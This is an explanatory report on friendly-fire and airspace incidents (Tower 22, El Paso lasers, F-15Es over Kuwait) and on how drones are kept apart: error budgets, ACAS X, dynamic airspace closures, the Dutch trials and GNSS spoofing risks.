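On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported a preliminary explanation from two unnamed US officials. An American drone was returning to the base at the same time, and the defenders might have confused the two. If so, they made an association error, attributing one aircraft's friendly identity to another.

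The Army's investigation reached a different conclusion. According to a partly censored copy of the report obtained by The Washington Post (2025), the night crew was watching the American drone finish its flight at 5:30 a.m. A minute later, a screen pinged and showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the American drone, the base's powerful surveillance camera stayed pointed at it, and nobody assessed the object or told people to take cover. The attack drone struck at 5:35.

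The early explanation was right that a friendly drone was landing, and that it mattered. But in the published findings, the friendly drone was a distraction, and investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft" rather than a mistaken identification. Some doubt remains, because crew members told investigators that they had not seen that aircraft on their screens. They described two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The Army also withheld more than half of the report.

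The radar detected the object and raised an alert automatically, but it could not distinguish a drone from other objects. People decided where to point the camera and whether to sound the alarm. According to The Washington Post, an enlisted soldier was in charge of the shift instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with a landing.

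More data sharing would probably have made little difference. The crew already had the unknown track, the friendly drone's position and a warning, received about 90 minutes before the strike, that militias were discussing an attack. Since the friendly drone's position was known, software could have raised an alarm for any other object flying towards the base. But a radar that can't distinguish drones from birds would also set off the alarm for birds, and soldiers would eventually stop taking shelter if it sounded ten times a night.

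A better radar would have eased that problem. The base had asked for one, along with a system that could shoot drones down, but the Army's regional command refused both requests. Afterwards the Army cut night shifts from 12 hours to eight, put more leaders on duty and gave the crews more training. These changes are suited to preventing lapses in attention.

### The El Paso lasers

In February 2026, US agencies twice fired anti-drone lasers near El Paso, Texas, and the FAA closed airspace both times. On 11 February, the FAA announced a ten-day stop to all flights over the city, then reopened the airspace after a few hours. Airlines cancelled 14 flights, and some medical flights had to change their routes. According to anonymous sources cited by the Texas Tribune, the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a military laser near the Army's Fort Bliss, and nobody had coordinated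 this with the FAA.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave another explanation at the time, saying that the government had stopped an incursion by Mexican cartel drones and that "the threat has been neutralized". Washington Examiner's *FAA again closes Texas airspace after military shoots down CBP drone* (2026) relays a report that CBP had fired at objects later identified as party balloons, and adds that it was still unclear whether the agency had hit any cartel drone. According to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the laser did not hit a target. The balloon report is plausible, but no official account has confirmed it.

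The second incident is much better established. On 26 February, the military shot down a CBP drone with a laser. The FAA, CBP and the Pentagon acknowledged in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, and members of Congress said it belonged to CBP. The FAA closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, south-east of El Paso, but airline flights continued.

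None of these accounts describes what the lasers' software reported to its users, so it is unclear whether a program labelled the balloon or the drone a threat. People authorised the lasers, and people at the FAA decided to close the airspace.

Expectations may have influenced the crews. The Department of Homeland Security told Congress that it detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. When so many drones belong to smugglers and so few to the government, an operator will naturally suspect the next one.

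Data sharing would not have identified a balloon, which files no flight plan and sends no signals. That takes a better camera or enough time to see whether the object drifts with the wind. But the CBP drone had an operator who presumably knew where it was. If the laser crew had received its position in time and matched it with the track on their screen, they would have had good reason not to fire. The Washington Examiner attributes the loss to an apparent miscommunication between the two agencies. Without an investigation, nobody outside them can tell whether CBP failed to send the information or the crew failed to use it.

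The FAA closed the airspace because it did not know where and when the laser would be fired. A laser beam can endanger an aircraft beyond its target, so stopping flights is the cautious choice without that information. Advance notice could have reduced a citywide shutdown to a small closure around the test. Duffy later said that closing the airspace had not been a mistake and that he did not think poor communication had caused the trouble. This is hard to reconcile with the anonymous accounts that the Pentagon and the FAA were due to meet about the laser later that month.

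*Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in March to test the lasers together. The tests should help the FAA judge how much airspace a laser requires, but they would not help a laser crew identify a drone's owner. *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026) describes how the New Mexico congressman was still trying in June to make the Pentagon report on its coordination with other agencies.

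### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most costly of these incidents is also the hardest to explain. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official account from the US command for the Middle East, reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. The fighters went down at 7:03 a.m. on 2 March 2026 in Kuwait (11:03 p.m. on 1 March, US Eastern time). All six crew members ejected safely.

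CENTCOM did not say which weapon hit the jets. According to early rumours, it was fired by a Patriot battery, which would have made the incident closely resemble 2003. Within two days, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was more likely responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Rogoway (2026), on the defence news site TWZ, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles, one at each jet. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still called that claim uncorroborated after Iranian state television broadcast an interview in June about the incident.

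Such an attack could have started because a track had no friendly identity. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that a fighter's IFF automatically challenges an object once the radar detects it, and that the codes change over time. An out-of-date code could therefore have left the F-15Es unidentified. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) says it was also unclear whether the aircraft shared a data link, which could have shown the F-15Es as friendly on the Kuwaiti pilot's display.

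A missing identity does not easily explain the rest of the incident. The video, which nobody has authenticated, appears to show the F/A-18 close behind an F-15E in clear morning light. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by eye. The Kuwaiti pilot was probably close enough to do so. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) cites a former F/A-18 pilot who said an accidental launch might account for one loss but not three.

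The same pilot suggested one way bad data could have gone uncorrected even after a close look. A controller on the ground might have directed the fighter towards the wrong aircraft, and the fighter's pilot might then have "seen what he wanted to see". He thought even this was "bordering on implausible". But in 1994, the pilots of two US F-15s looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, misidentified them and shot them down, killing 26 people.

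Binnie reports another possible source of confusion. In the interview on Iranian television, masked men said that they had bombed a US camp in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters, flying below 15 metres to avoid radar, and that the raid had led the Kuwaitis to fire on the Americans. Iran has an interest in taking credit, but if the story is true, the Kuwaiti crews knew that hostile jets were nearby and had only intermittent tracks of them, so an unidentified fighter would have looked especially suspicious.

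A modern fighter does much of the preparation for a shot automatically. The former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that in combat mode the radar forms a track almost immediately and points the missile's heat sensor at it, and that a cue shows the pilot when the target is in range. The pilot fires the missile by pressing the trigger. If the reports of a single F/A-18 are right, the same pilot made all three decisions to fire.

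CENTCOM said it was investigating, but the cause is still not publicly known. Nine months later, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still gave only CENTCOM's original account. Better data sharing might have kept the F/A-18 from approaching the F-15Es. But if the video is genuine, the pilot had a chance to correct any mistake in the data by looking out of the cockpit, and something other than missing data must explain why he didn't.

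A similar shootdown, for which an investigation has been published, is further evidence that national boundaries alone are not to blame. In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on an American aircraft carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Abraham adds that they criticised the ship's internal checks and the lack of cohesion among the naval units. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The investigation into that incident is still under way.

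However much data allies share, crews will sometimes have to decide whether to engage an aircraft they cannot identify, and they should not treat silence as hostile. About 200 fighters had taken part in the US operation by 3 March, according to CENTCOM's commander. If 200 friendly fighters are flying, 2 percent of them fail to answer an IFF challenge, and two enemy fighters are also in the air, then four friends and two enemies will be silent. A silent fighter is therefore twice as likely to be a friend as an enemy. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine reached the same conclusion from training, saying that flying without a transponder is "not a basis to engage" and that a crew should wait for some sign of hostile intent.

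## Keeping drones apart when positions are uncertain

To prevent a collision between two friendly drones, their operators need to know where each one is, but every position they have is slightly wrong and slightly old. Deconfliction deals with this by leaving enough empty air around each drone to cover the likely error.

Drones have much less room for error than airliners. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) puts the usual minimum separation at about 5 nautical miles for crewed aircraft and 50 to 200 metres for drones. A position error of 30 metres is 0.3 percent of the separation for crewed aircraft, but 60 percent of a 50-metre separation between drones.

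### Reserving space before take-off

The block of air that an operator reserves in a flight intent has to be wider than the planned route. If a drone's satellite position can be off by 10 metres, and a gust can push it 15 metres off course before the autopilot corrects, the block has to extend at least 25 metres on each side of the route.

The reservation also needs a time margin. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second covers a 3-kilometre route in 200 seconds in still air, but needs 300 seconds against a headwind of 5 metres per second. An operator who reserves the whole route as one block must hold all of it for 300 seconds. If the operator divides it into six blocks of 500 metres, the first is free after 50 seconds and the last is not needed until 167 seconds. Smaller blocks leave more airspace for others, but a delayed drone is more likely to be in a block after its reservation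 has ended.

Operators often use different traffic management services, so two services could approve overlapping flight plans at once. ASTM F3548, an international standard for these services, prevents this with a shared directory that records which services have plans in each area and gives every plan a version number. Before adding a plan, a service fetches the nearby plans from the other services and checks for overlaps. It then sends the directory the version numbers of the plans it checked. If any number is out of date, the directory rejects the new plan and the service must check again.

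This keeps the services' records consistent with each other, but the records may still not match the drone's actual position. Suppose an operator moves a flight from 60 metres up to 90, and the new route fails to upload to the drone. Every service now lists the drone at 90 metres, so another operator can reserve the air at 60 metres, where the drone is still flying.

A European design instead stores the plans centrally. Teutsch and Petersen, in *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Manned and Unmanned Operations in Shared Airspace*, describe a common information service that acts as the "single point of truth" about drones' planned operations. With one master copy, services are less likely to work from different versions, but an error or breakdown in the central store affects every service.

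If a drone leaves its reserved volume, other operators need to know quickly. In the European design, monitoring software compares the drone's reported position with its accepted plan and alerts its traffic service, which warns air traffic control. Under the ASTM standard, the service also publishes a new volume around the stray drone so that others can avoid it. These alerts depend on accurate and recent position data. If a drone drifts sideways at 5 metres per second and its reports are three seconds old, it can be 15 metres outside its volume before the software detects that it has left. Setting the alarm to go off 15 metres inside the edge would make up for that delay, but would also trigger alerts for drones that would have stayed inside.

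### An error budget for two drones

An error budget adds up the possible sources of error in an estimate. Suppose a traffic service on the ground is tracking two drones flying straight at each other at 20 metres per second each, so the gap between them closes at 40 metres per second. The service's position data are three seconds old, and each drone's navigation can be off by 10 metres.

| Source of error | Calculation | Error in the estimated distance |
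|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40 m/s × 3 s | 120 m |
| First drone's navigation | | 10 m |
| Second drone's navigation | | 10 m |
| Worst case | 120 + 10 + 10 | 140 m |

If the service's screen shows the drones 300 metres apart, the true distance may be only 160 metres. At the drones' closing speed, the operators would then have 3.5 seconds less than they think. Wind and manoeuvres can add to the error.

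The two navigation errors will rarely both be at their worst in the same direction, so if they are independent, they typically combine to about 14 metres instead of 20. The 120 metres is a bias, because old data always make approaching drones look further apart than they are.

As with the friendly jet's late position, time stamps would remove much of this bias, because the service could move each drone forward by three seconds. The error in the reported speed would remain. Rahman and colleagues' study uses the accuracy classes of ADS-L, a lightweight broadcast system proposed for European drones, which include speed errors of up to 1, 3 or 10 metres per second. In the most accurate class, three seconds adds 3 metres of error for each drone, and the worst case falls from 140 metres to 26. In the least accurate class, the worst case is still 80 metres. A drone that starts to turn with a sideways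 acceleration of 3 metres per second squared will also be 13.5 metres from its predicted position after three seconds.

Software on board one of the drones has an advantage over the ground service because it receives that drone's position almost immediately. Only the other drone's data are old, so without time stamps the software's worst error is 80 metres (20 × 3, plus 20 for navigation).

Data can reach this age through ordinary message loss. Rahman and colleagues simulated drones that sent one update per second, with 80 percent of updates arriving. If losses are independent, three updates in a row go missing 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³), or about once in 125. In a real city this could happen more often, since a drone that flies behind a tower may lose several messages in a row.

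### Predicting a conflict

The simplest detection software assumes that both drones will keep flying straight. If x is the position of the other drone relative to this one, and V is the velocity at which this drone is approaching it, the time until they are closest is

t = (V · x) / |V|²,

and the distance between them at that moment is d = |x − Vt|. The software draws a protected zone of radius R around the other drone. If d is less than R, this drone will enter the zone after t − √(R² − d²) / |V| seconds.

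Suppose the two drones are 800 metres apart along their direction of flight, on parallel paths 30 metres apart, and R is 50 metres. They will pass each other in 20 seconds, and the first will enter the zone in 19 seconds. Software with a look-ahead time of 15 seconds, the value Rahman and colleagues used, will report the conflict four seconds from now. If it overestimates the distance by 140 metres, the warning will come 3.5 seconds later than that, leaving 11.5 seconds to manoeuvre.

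Navigation errors can also hide a conflict, especially when the paths only just cross the edge of the zone. Rahman and colleagues calculated the risk for two drones that would pass 45 metres apart when the minimum was 50. They used the ADS-L class in which 95 percent of reported positions are within 30 metres of the true position. With a look-ahead of five seconds, the software failed to detect the conflict before the drones came within 50 metres of each other in 0.319 percent of cases. With seven seconds, the rate fell to 0.025 percent, because the software had two more chances to detect the conflict.

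These figures are probably too optimistic. The study uses a standard deviation of about 6.1 metres for each coordinate, but the standard formula gives 12.3 metres if 95 percent of positions fall within 30 metres. The simulated drones therefore navigated about twice as accurately as that class requires. With the larger error, each check would miss this conflict about 39 percent of the time instead of 28 percent, and the failure rate for a five-second look-ahead would be roughly 1 percent.

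The calculation also treats every check as independent. But satellite navigation errors often change slowly, for instance when signals bounce off the same building for several seconds. If an error like this makes the drones look 55 metres apart instead of 45, the next check will probably repeat the mistake. If the error doesn't change at all, looking further ahead gives no benefit.

Once the software has found a conflict, it must choose a new velocity. One method, Velocity Obstacle, makes the smallest change that avoids the protected zone, which leaves no margin for error in the measured position. The other method in the study, Modified Voltage Potential, pushes the drone directly away from the predicted point of closest approach. Rahman and colleagues found in simulations that Modified Voltage Potential prevented more losses of separation than Velocity Obstacle, particularly when the drones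 were approaching each other slowly. In the example above, the drone needs another 20 metres of separation in 20 seconds, or a sideways speed of about 1 metre per second. If it waits until five seconds before the closest approach, it needs 4 metres per second.

### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

The collision-avoidance computer on airliners, called TCAS, projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and tests possible climbs and descents. Simulations suggest that it reduces collision risk about 8-fold if one aircraft has it and 62-fold if both do and their pilots follow its instructions, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). But TCAS works from a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position, and its many hand-written rules are hard to adapt to new kinds of aircraft.

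Its successor, ACAS X, has versions for large drones (ACAS Xu) and small drones (ACAS sXu). The system first builds a separate track from each source, such as a transponder or radar, and works out which tracks belong to the same aircraft. It then takes the best source for each aircraft and represents the aircraft's position as a set of possible positions, each weighted by its likelihood.

The system looks up each possibility in a table that engineers computed in advance. For horizontal manoeuvres, the table covers combinations of distance, bearing, relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are at similar heights. Each entry gives the expected penalty for every available manoeuvre. A collision has a very large penalty. Alerts and reversed instructions have small ones, which keep the drone from swerving at every passing aircraft.

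A program computes the table by working backwards from the moment of collision. At each step, it accounts for how the other aircraft might randomly speed up, slow down or turn, and how long a pilot might take to respond. It then calculates the average penalty for each manoeuvre, assuming that every later choice is the best one available.

The table below shows a simplified lookup with made-up costs. The system is unsure whether the other aircraft is slightly above or slightly below.

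| Action | Cost if the other aircraft is above | Cost if it is below | Average cost, 70% chance it is above | Average cost, 50% chance it is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 80 | 2 | 56.6 | 41 |
| Descend | 2 | 80 | 25.4 | 41 |
| Wait | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If there is a 70 percent chance that the other aircraft is above, the system descends. At 50 percent it waits, because a manoeuvre is as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one and the next reading may show where the other aircraft is. A system that used only its best guess would treat a 51 percent chance as a certainty. Katz and colleagues describe the real logic also waiting when two aircraft are at the same altitude and still some way apart.

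If both aircraft have ACAS Xu, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a restriction, such as "do not turn left". Drones need to coordinate their turns because ACAS Xu gives them gentler climbs and descents than airliners make, and adds horizontal manoeuvres to compensate. Two drones that meet head-on should both turn the same way, for instance to their right, while a drone that overtakes another should turn the opposite way from it.

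ACAS X can allow for an error only if its tracking software has information about it. If a position is three seconds old but carries the wrong time, the weighted possibilities will all cluster around the wrong place, and the system will choose an instruction without allowing for the error. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that ACAS X inherits the weaknesses of its surveillance data. According to FAA guidance cited in the survey, tracking faults can cause false instructions in the airliner version, and an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat.

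Small drones make the problem harder. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) explains that ACAS sXu finds other aircraft with on-board sensors, usually radar, or through a shared data link. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) points out that such sensors are difficult to fit on a small drone. It adds that most avoidance logic was designed for large drones and gives fairly simple instructions, while small drones in dense traffic need a finer choice of manoeuvres. Small drones also need a different definition of a near mid-air collision. For crewed aircraft, it means coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two delivery drones could come within that horizontal distance while keeping the separation their operators intended, so researchers have proposed smaller limits.

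### Closing airspace while drones are flying

A dynamic restriction closes a block of airspace after drones have taken off, for example to let an ambulance helicopter through. In CANSO's *Managing risk in controlled airspace*, Andres Van Swalm, chief executive of the drone traffic software company Unifly, says a controller should be able to impose one with a single action, after which "all drones automatically land or vacate the area." The drones can only comply if several kinds of data are available.

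| What the closure needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Delivery of the notice to every drone or its operator | A drone that is out of contact continues on its old route |
| An acknowledgement from each one | The controller can't tell which drones never received the notice |
| A current map on the drone | The drone avoids the boundary of an earlier closure |
| A safe exit or landing place | Drones crowd together at one edge, or land on a road |

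Suppose 50 drones are in the area and each has a 99 percent chance of receiving the notice. If the chances are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one drone will miss it. If drones acknowledged the notice, the controller could see which ones had missed it.

Teutsch and Petersen describe closing a block of airspace to drones in stages. The traffic service warns operators about 10 minutes before the closure, then sends a second warning at least two minutes before it, telling them to leave. Controllers send crewed aircraft through only after the service has confirmed from the drones' reported positions that the block is empty. A later version of the procedure gives the second warning four minutes ahead.

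The time a drone needs to leave the block is its distance from the boundary divided by its speed over the ground. A drone 3 kilometres inside the block needs 200 seconds at 15 metres per second, more than two minutes. Against a headwind of 5 metres per second it needs 300 seconds, more than four minutes. It may have to land inside the block, or leave by a different side if its battery allows and no other drone has reserved the air there. Only cooperative drones report their positions, so a block that looks empty may still contain a drone.

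In early European simulations involving controllers, the drone side always agreed to a change, so this difficulty did not arise. Teutsch and Petersen call this unrealistic because a drone may not be able to leave in time.

### The Dutch trials near Schiphol

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) tested dynamic airspace reconfiguration, in which air traffic control and drone services hand blocks of airspace back and forth at short notice. Its trials were part of ENSURE, a European research project. ASDNews' *Indra and ENAIRE Validate the Safe and Effective Integration* (2026) describes the project's Spanish trial of an interface for exchanging data between air traffic control and drone services.

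The Dutch scenario involved navy drones over the North Sea, next to the approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. When a drone's mission changed, its traffic service requested different blocks of airspace. If an airspace manager approved the request, approach controllers had to keep airliners out of those blocks. No rule specified a minimum distance, so the controllers assumed 1.5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

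Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Tactical Drone Mission Changes*, report a first round of simulations with three former controllers, one as airspace manager and two handling simulated airliners. The controller closest to the blocks of airspace reserved for drones had by far the highest workload. The blocks had height limits, so airliners could have flown over them, but this controller was too busy to work out the heights and sent the airliners around the sides, sometimes before a block was active. Limiting a block's height therefore helps little if controllers route airliners around it anyway.

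In one run, the airspace manager could not tell whether a second request added to the first or replaced it, so they did not know which plan was in force, even though the software had delivered the data correctly. The manager's rating of their own awareness of the situation fell to 2.3 out of 6, compared with a typical 4.5.

*UAS In-flight Mission Changes* (Teutsch, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the final tests, held in January 2026. In simulations with 24 to 32 arrivals an hour, the team changed the drone blocks with 12, 6, 3 or 0 minutes' notice. A real drone also flew at a test site in Marknesse, and software shifted its coordinates so that it appeared on the controllers' screens over the North Sea. This tested the data connection without putting the drone near airliners.

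The busiest controller's workload rose as notice shortened, reaching "extreme effort" with no notice. Their awareness rating fell from 5 out of 6 without any drone blocks to 3 with no notice. The researchers concluded that about 10 minutes' notice was manageable, though with a high workload, and that the system did not support controllers enough with less than 6 minutes. The airspace manager's workload stayed low throughout, so adding a manager did not remove the bottleneck.

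The team also tested how early an alarm should sound when a drone is about to leave its block. Awareness was highest with a buffer of 30 seconds, which is 450 metres for a drone flying at 15 metres per second. With a 20-second buffer, the controller and the manager did not really notice the drone's symbol among the surrounding traffic. Teutsch and colleagues recommend a buffer of at least 30 seconds. Even after a year of improvements, the participants rated their trust in the automation at about 3 out of 6 and its usability at about 50 out of 100.

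These results come from very few people, who kept the same roles throughout, so the exact scores mean little. The rise in workload with shorter notice is more convincing because it is large and the participants explained it the same way afterwards. But the trials mainly tested whether controllers could move airliners out of the way of drones. They provide much less evidence about whether drones can clear a block in time for an airliner or a helicopter, which is what a dynamic restriction requires.

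### How often telemetry may be wrong

All of these methods rely on telemetry, the stream of data a drone sends about its identity, position and movement. *Safe drone flight* (Blamey, Rushton and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, worked with the Open University to investigate how often those data could be wrong before flying became unacceptably dangerous.

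The team listed hazards such as mid-air collisions and estimated how serious each would be if telemetry failed. They used European safety guidance to set a maximum failure rate for each level of seriousness. For basic services in low-risk airspace, the telemetry could be wrong up to once in 1,000 hours of operation. For the most advanced services in the riskiest airspace, the limit was once in a million hours. For the stages in between, the strictest limit was once in 100,000 hours. If a country's drones flew a total of 10,000 hours a day, that limit would allow one failure every ten days.

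The project also developed DroneBox, a prototype that uses mobile phones to detect nearby drones. Trusted people such as police officers would carry the phones, and the system would store each detection in a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Traffic managers could then check a drone's own reports against these detections without needing a network of new ground stations.

Blamey and colleagues tested DroneBox only in a simulation that did not include height. They concluded that it could suit short, low-altitude operations in cities, where enough phones would be on the ground. In one setting, each phone searched for one second and then rested for two to save power, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second would move 40 metres during each rest. A blockchain also can't correct a position the phone recorded wrongly. The project set useful targets for telemetry but did not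 show that DroneBox or any other system meets them.

### Military corridors and live data

Military corridors, height bands and time slots are forms of procedural separation, which relies on rules agreed before take-off. This method needs a current plan but very little live data. A drone can stay in its corridor even if jamming cuts its radio link, as long as it can still navigate, and an artillery battery can avoid the corridor without knowing where the drone is.

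Reserving airspace for a fixed period can leave it empty for much of that time. Suppose commanders reserve a corridor 20 kilometres long for one hour. A drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses it in about 13 minutes, so for the other 47 minutes the battery avoids firing through an empty corridor. With live tracking, it could fire as soon as the drone had passed.

Some armies are adding live data to these procedures. Euro Security's *Real-time situational awareness* (2026), an article by an executive of the supplier Frequentis, reports that the German armed forces use a system that builds a continuous air picture from Remote ID broadcasts, and that its underlying software also accounts for artillery trajectories. Such a system could free a lot of airspace in peacetime. In war, these broadcasts also reveal a drone's position to the enemy, so crews have good reason to switch the transmitter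 off.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a more ambitious programme called ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution) in 2020. DARPA wanted software that could continuously plan safe routes for aircraft, drones and artillery fire above an army division, even when an enemy was disrupting communications. The programme combined planning algorithms with a network of sensors to locate aircraft, including those that were not reporting, and a virtual laboratory for testing the system. The announcement set out goals, so it is not evidence that the approach works in battle.

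Old data would limit any system of this kind. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second last reported its position five minutes ago, it could now be anywhere within 7.5 kilometres of that point. Clearing a circle that large would close far more airspace than a narrow corridor would, so even an army with good live tracking would need fallback procedures for when the reports stop.

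## Data falsified by an adversary

Falsified data are signals, messages, appearances or training examples that someone has deliberately made misleading. Operators know something is wrong when position reports stop, but they get no such warning when an opponent replaces the reports with false ones. The symptoms can look just like those of a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar scene, but the usual statistics for those problems no longer apply.

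### Natural and chosen inputs

An opponent, unlike the weather, searches for a drone's weaknesses. Suppose tanks come in 100 equally common paint patterns, and a drone always recognises 99 of them but never the other one, so its recall is 99 percent. An enemy who discovers which pattern the drone misses can paint every tank with it, reducing recall to zero without any change in the software.

An ordinary test estimates the average error, Σ p(x)e(x), where e(x) is the chance of an error on input x and p(x) is how often that input occurs. An opponent looks for the largest e(x) among the inputs it can produce. A test with a million pictures can estimate the average very precisely and still include no example of the worst case.

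Past failure rates don't predict future ones when an adversary is falsifying the data. A year without false signals may mean only that the adversary was saving them for a more important day. Retraining the model also works less well than it does against a natural change such as snow, because the adversary can respond by switching to another pattern.

Even after a crash, investigators may be unable to tell falsification from an accident. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that two Ukrainian drones sent against Russia hit a depot 40 kilometres inside Latvia on 7 May 2026. Ukraine's foreign minister blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them. Estonia has counted 39 entries into its airspace by Ukrainian drones, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*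 (2026). The country's defence minister said the possible causes included Russian interference and mistakes in setting routes.

Deliberate diversion is plausible, but Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, and jamming alone could have a similar effect. A drone that loses satellite navigation and flies 3 degrees off its heading will be 26 kilometres off course after 500 kilometres.

### False navigation signals

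A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, so a timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) explains that jamming drowns out these faint signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that lead the receiver to calculate a false position or time. Spoofing can succeed when the receiver treats any signal in the right format as coming from a satellite.

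Most measurements of this interference come from airliners. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, reports 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The aircraft recorded these losses automatically, so the figures don't depend on pilots filing reports. However, they can miss cases where a receiver accepts a false position and keeps working. Interference is concentrated in certain regions. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* relays a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries that more than 27 percent of flights in their region experienced interference in April 2025.

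Pilots report only a small share of spoofing and other interference. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a European count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. A presentation published by ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, found that pilots reported between 2.6 and 8.1 percent of detected interference. This implies a true number 12 to 38 times the reported one, somewhat below the estimate cited by RNT Foundation.

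Daily averages can also hide an attack. A GPS disruption affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands on 9 November 2026, according to *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026). *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (HEXBIRD, 2026), an analysis on a flight-data site, found that about 80 aircraft lost GPS for 19 minutes, while a daily interference map showed nothing unusual. Nineteen minutes is only 1.3 percent of a day, but a disruption that long could last for a small drone's entire delivery flight.

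The effects of spoofing can outlast the false signal. The ICAO presentation describes 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74 percent were broadcasting good position quality once they left the area, but about 10 percent still had the lowest rating when they reached oceanic airspace.

One proposed defence is authentication, which proves who sent a signal. Military satellite signals are encrypted, so every receiver needs secret keys, and an enemy may capture a cheap drone with the keys inside. Europe's Galileo satellites add a digital signature to their public messages. Checking the signature requires a compatible receiver, and it doesn't stop someone from recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it late.

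Other defences look for inconsistencies, such as signal strengths that don't vary as they should for satellites spread across the sky. The method in *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) checks for this using measurements that receivers already make, so it costs little.

An inertial sensor, which tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation, needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. A constant acceleration error of b metres per second squared produces a position error of ½bt² metres after t seconds. If b is 0.01, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

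Aircraft can also fall back on ground beacons and radar, but this can delay flights. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, attributes interference near Dallas in 2022 to spoofing. Pilots used ground-based navigation and radar guidance, and more than 230 departures were late. Small drones at low altitude often lack these backups.

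### False and missing identities

ADS-B and Remote ID messages do not prove who sent them, so someone can broadcast under another aircraft's identity, and a receiver that accepts the messages as genuine will attribute them to that aircraft. Someone can also switch off an aircraft's transmitter, and a system that relies on every aircraft broadcasting will then fail to detect it.

*GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that GAO auditors found flaws in text-based aircraft communications that could let someone send pilots fraudulent messages, such as a cancelled clearance. The FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems the auditors reviewed. It has agreed to strengthen authentication.

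Adding signatures to ADS-B would use up scarce radio capacity. A standard message has room for 56 bits of content, while a common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, so one signature would need ten messages. Aviation authorities would also have to issue keys to aircraft worldwide and cancel stolen keys, an administrative burden that encrypted military IFF shares.

A signature also can't show that the position is true. An aircraft with a spoofed satellite receiver would sign and broadcast its false position as if it were correct. Checking the position requires another source, such as the cameras, acoustic sensors and ground radars that GAO's *Transforming Aviation* lists among the ways drone operators detect aircraft. These sensors cost more than a radio receiver and cover less airspace.

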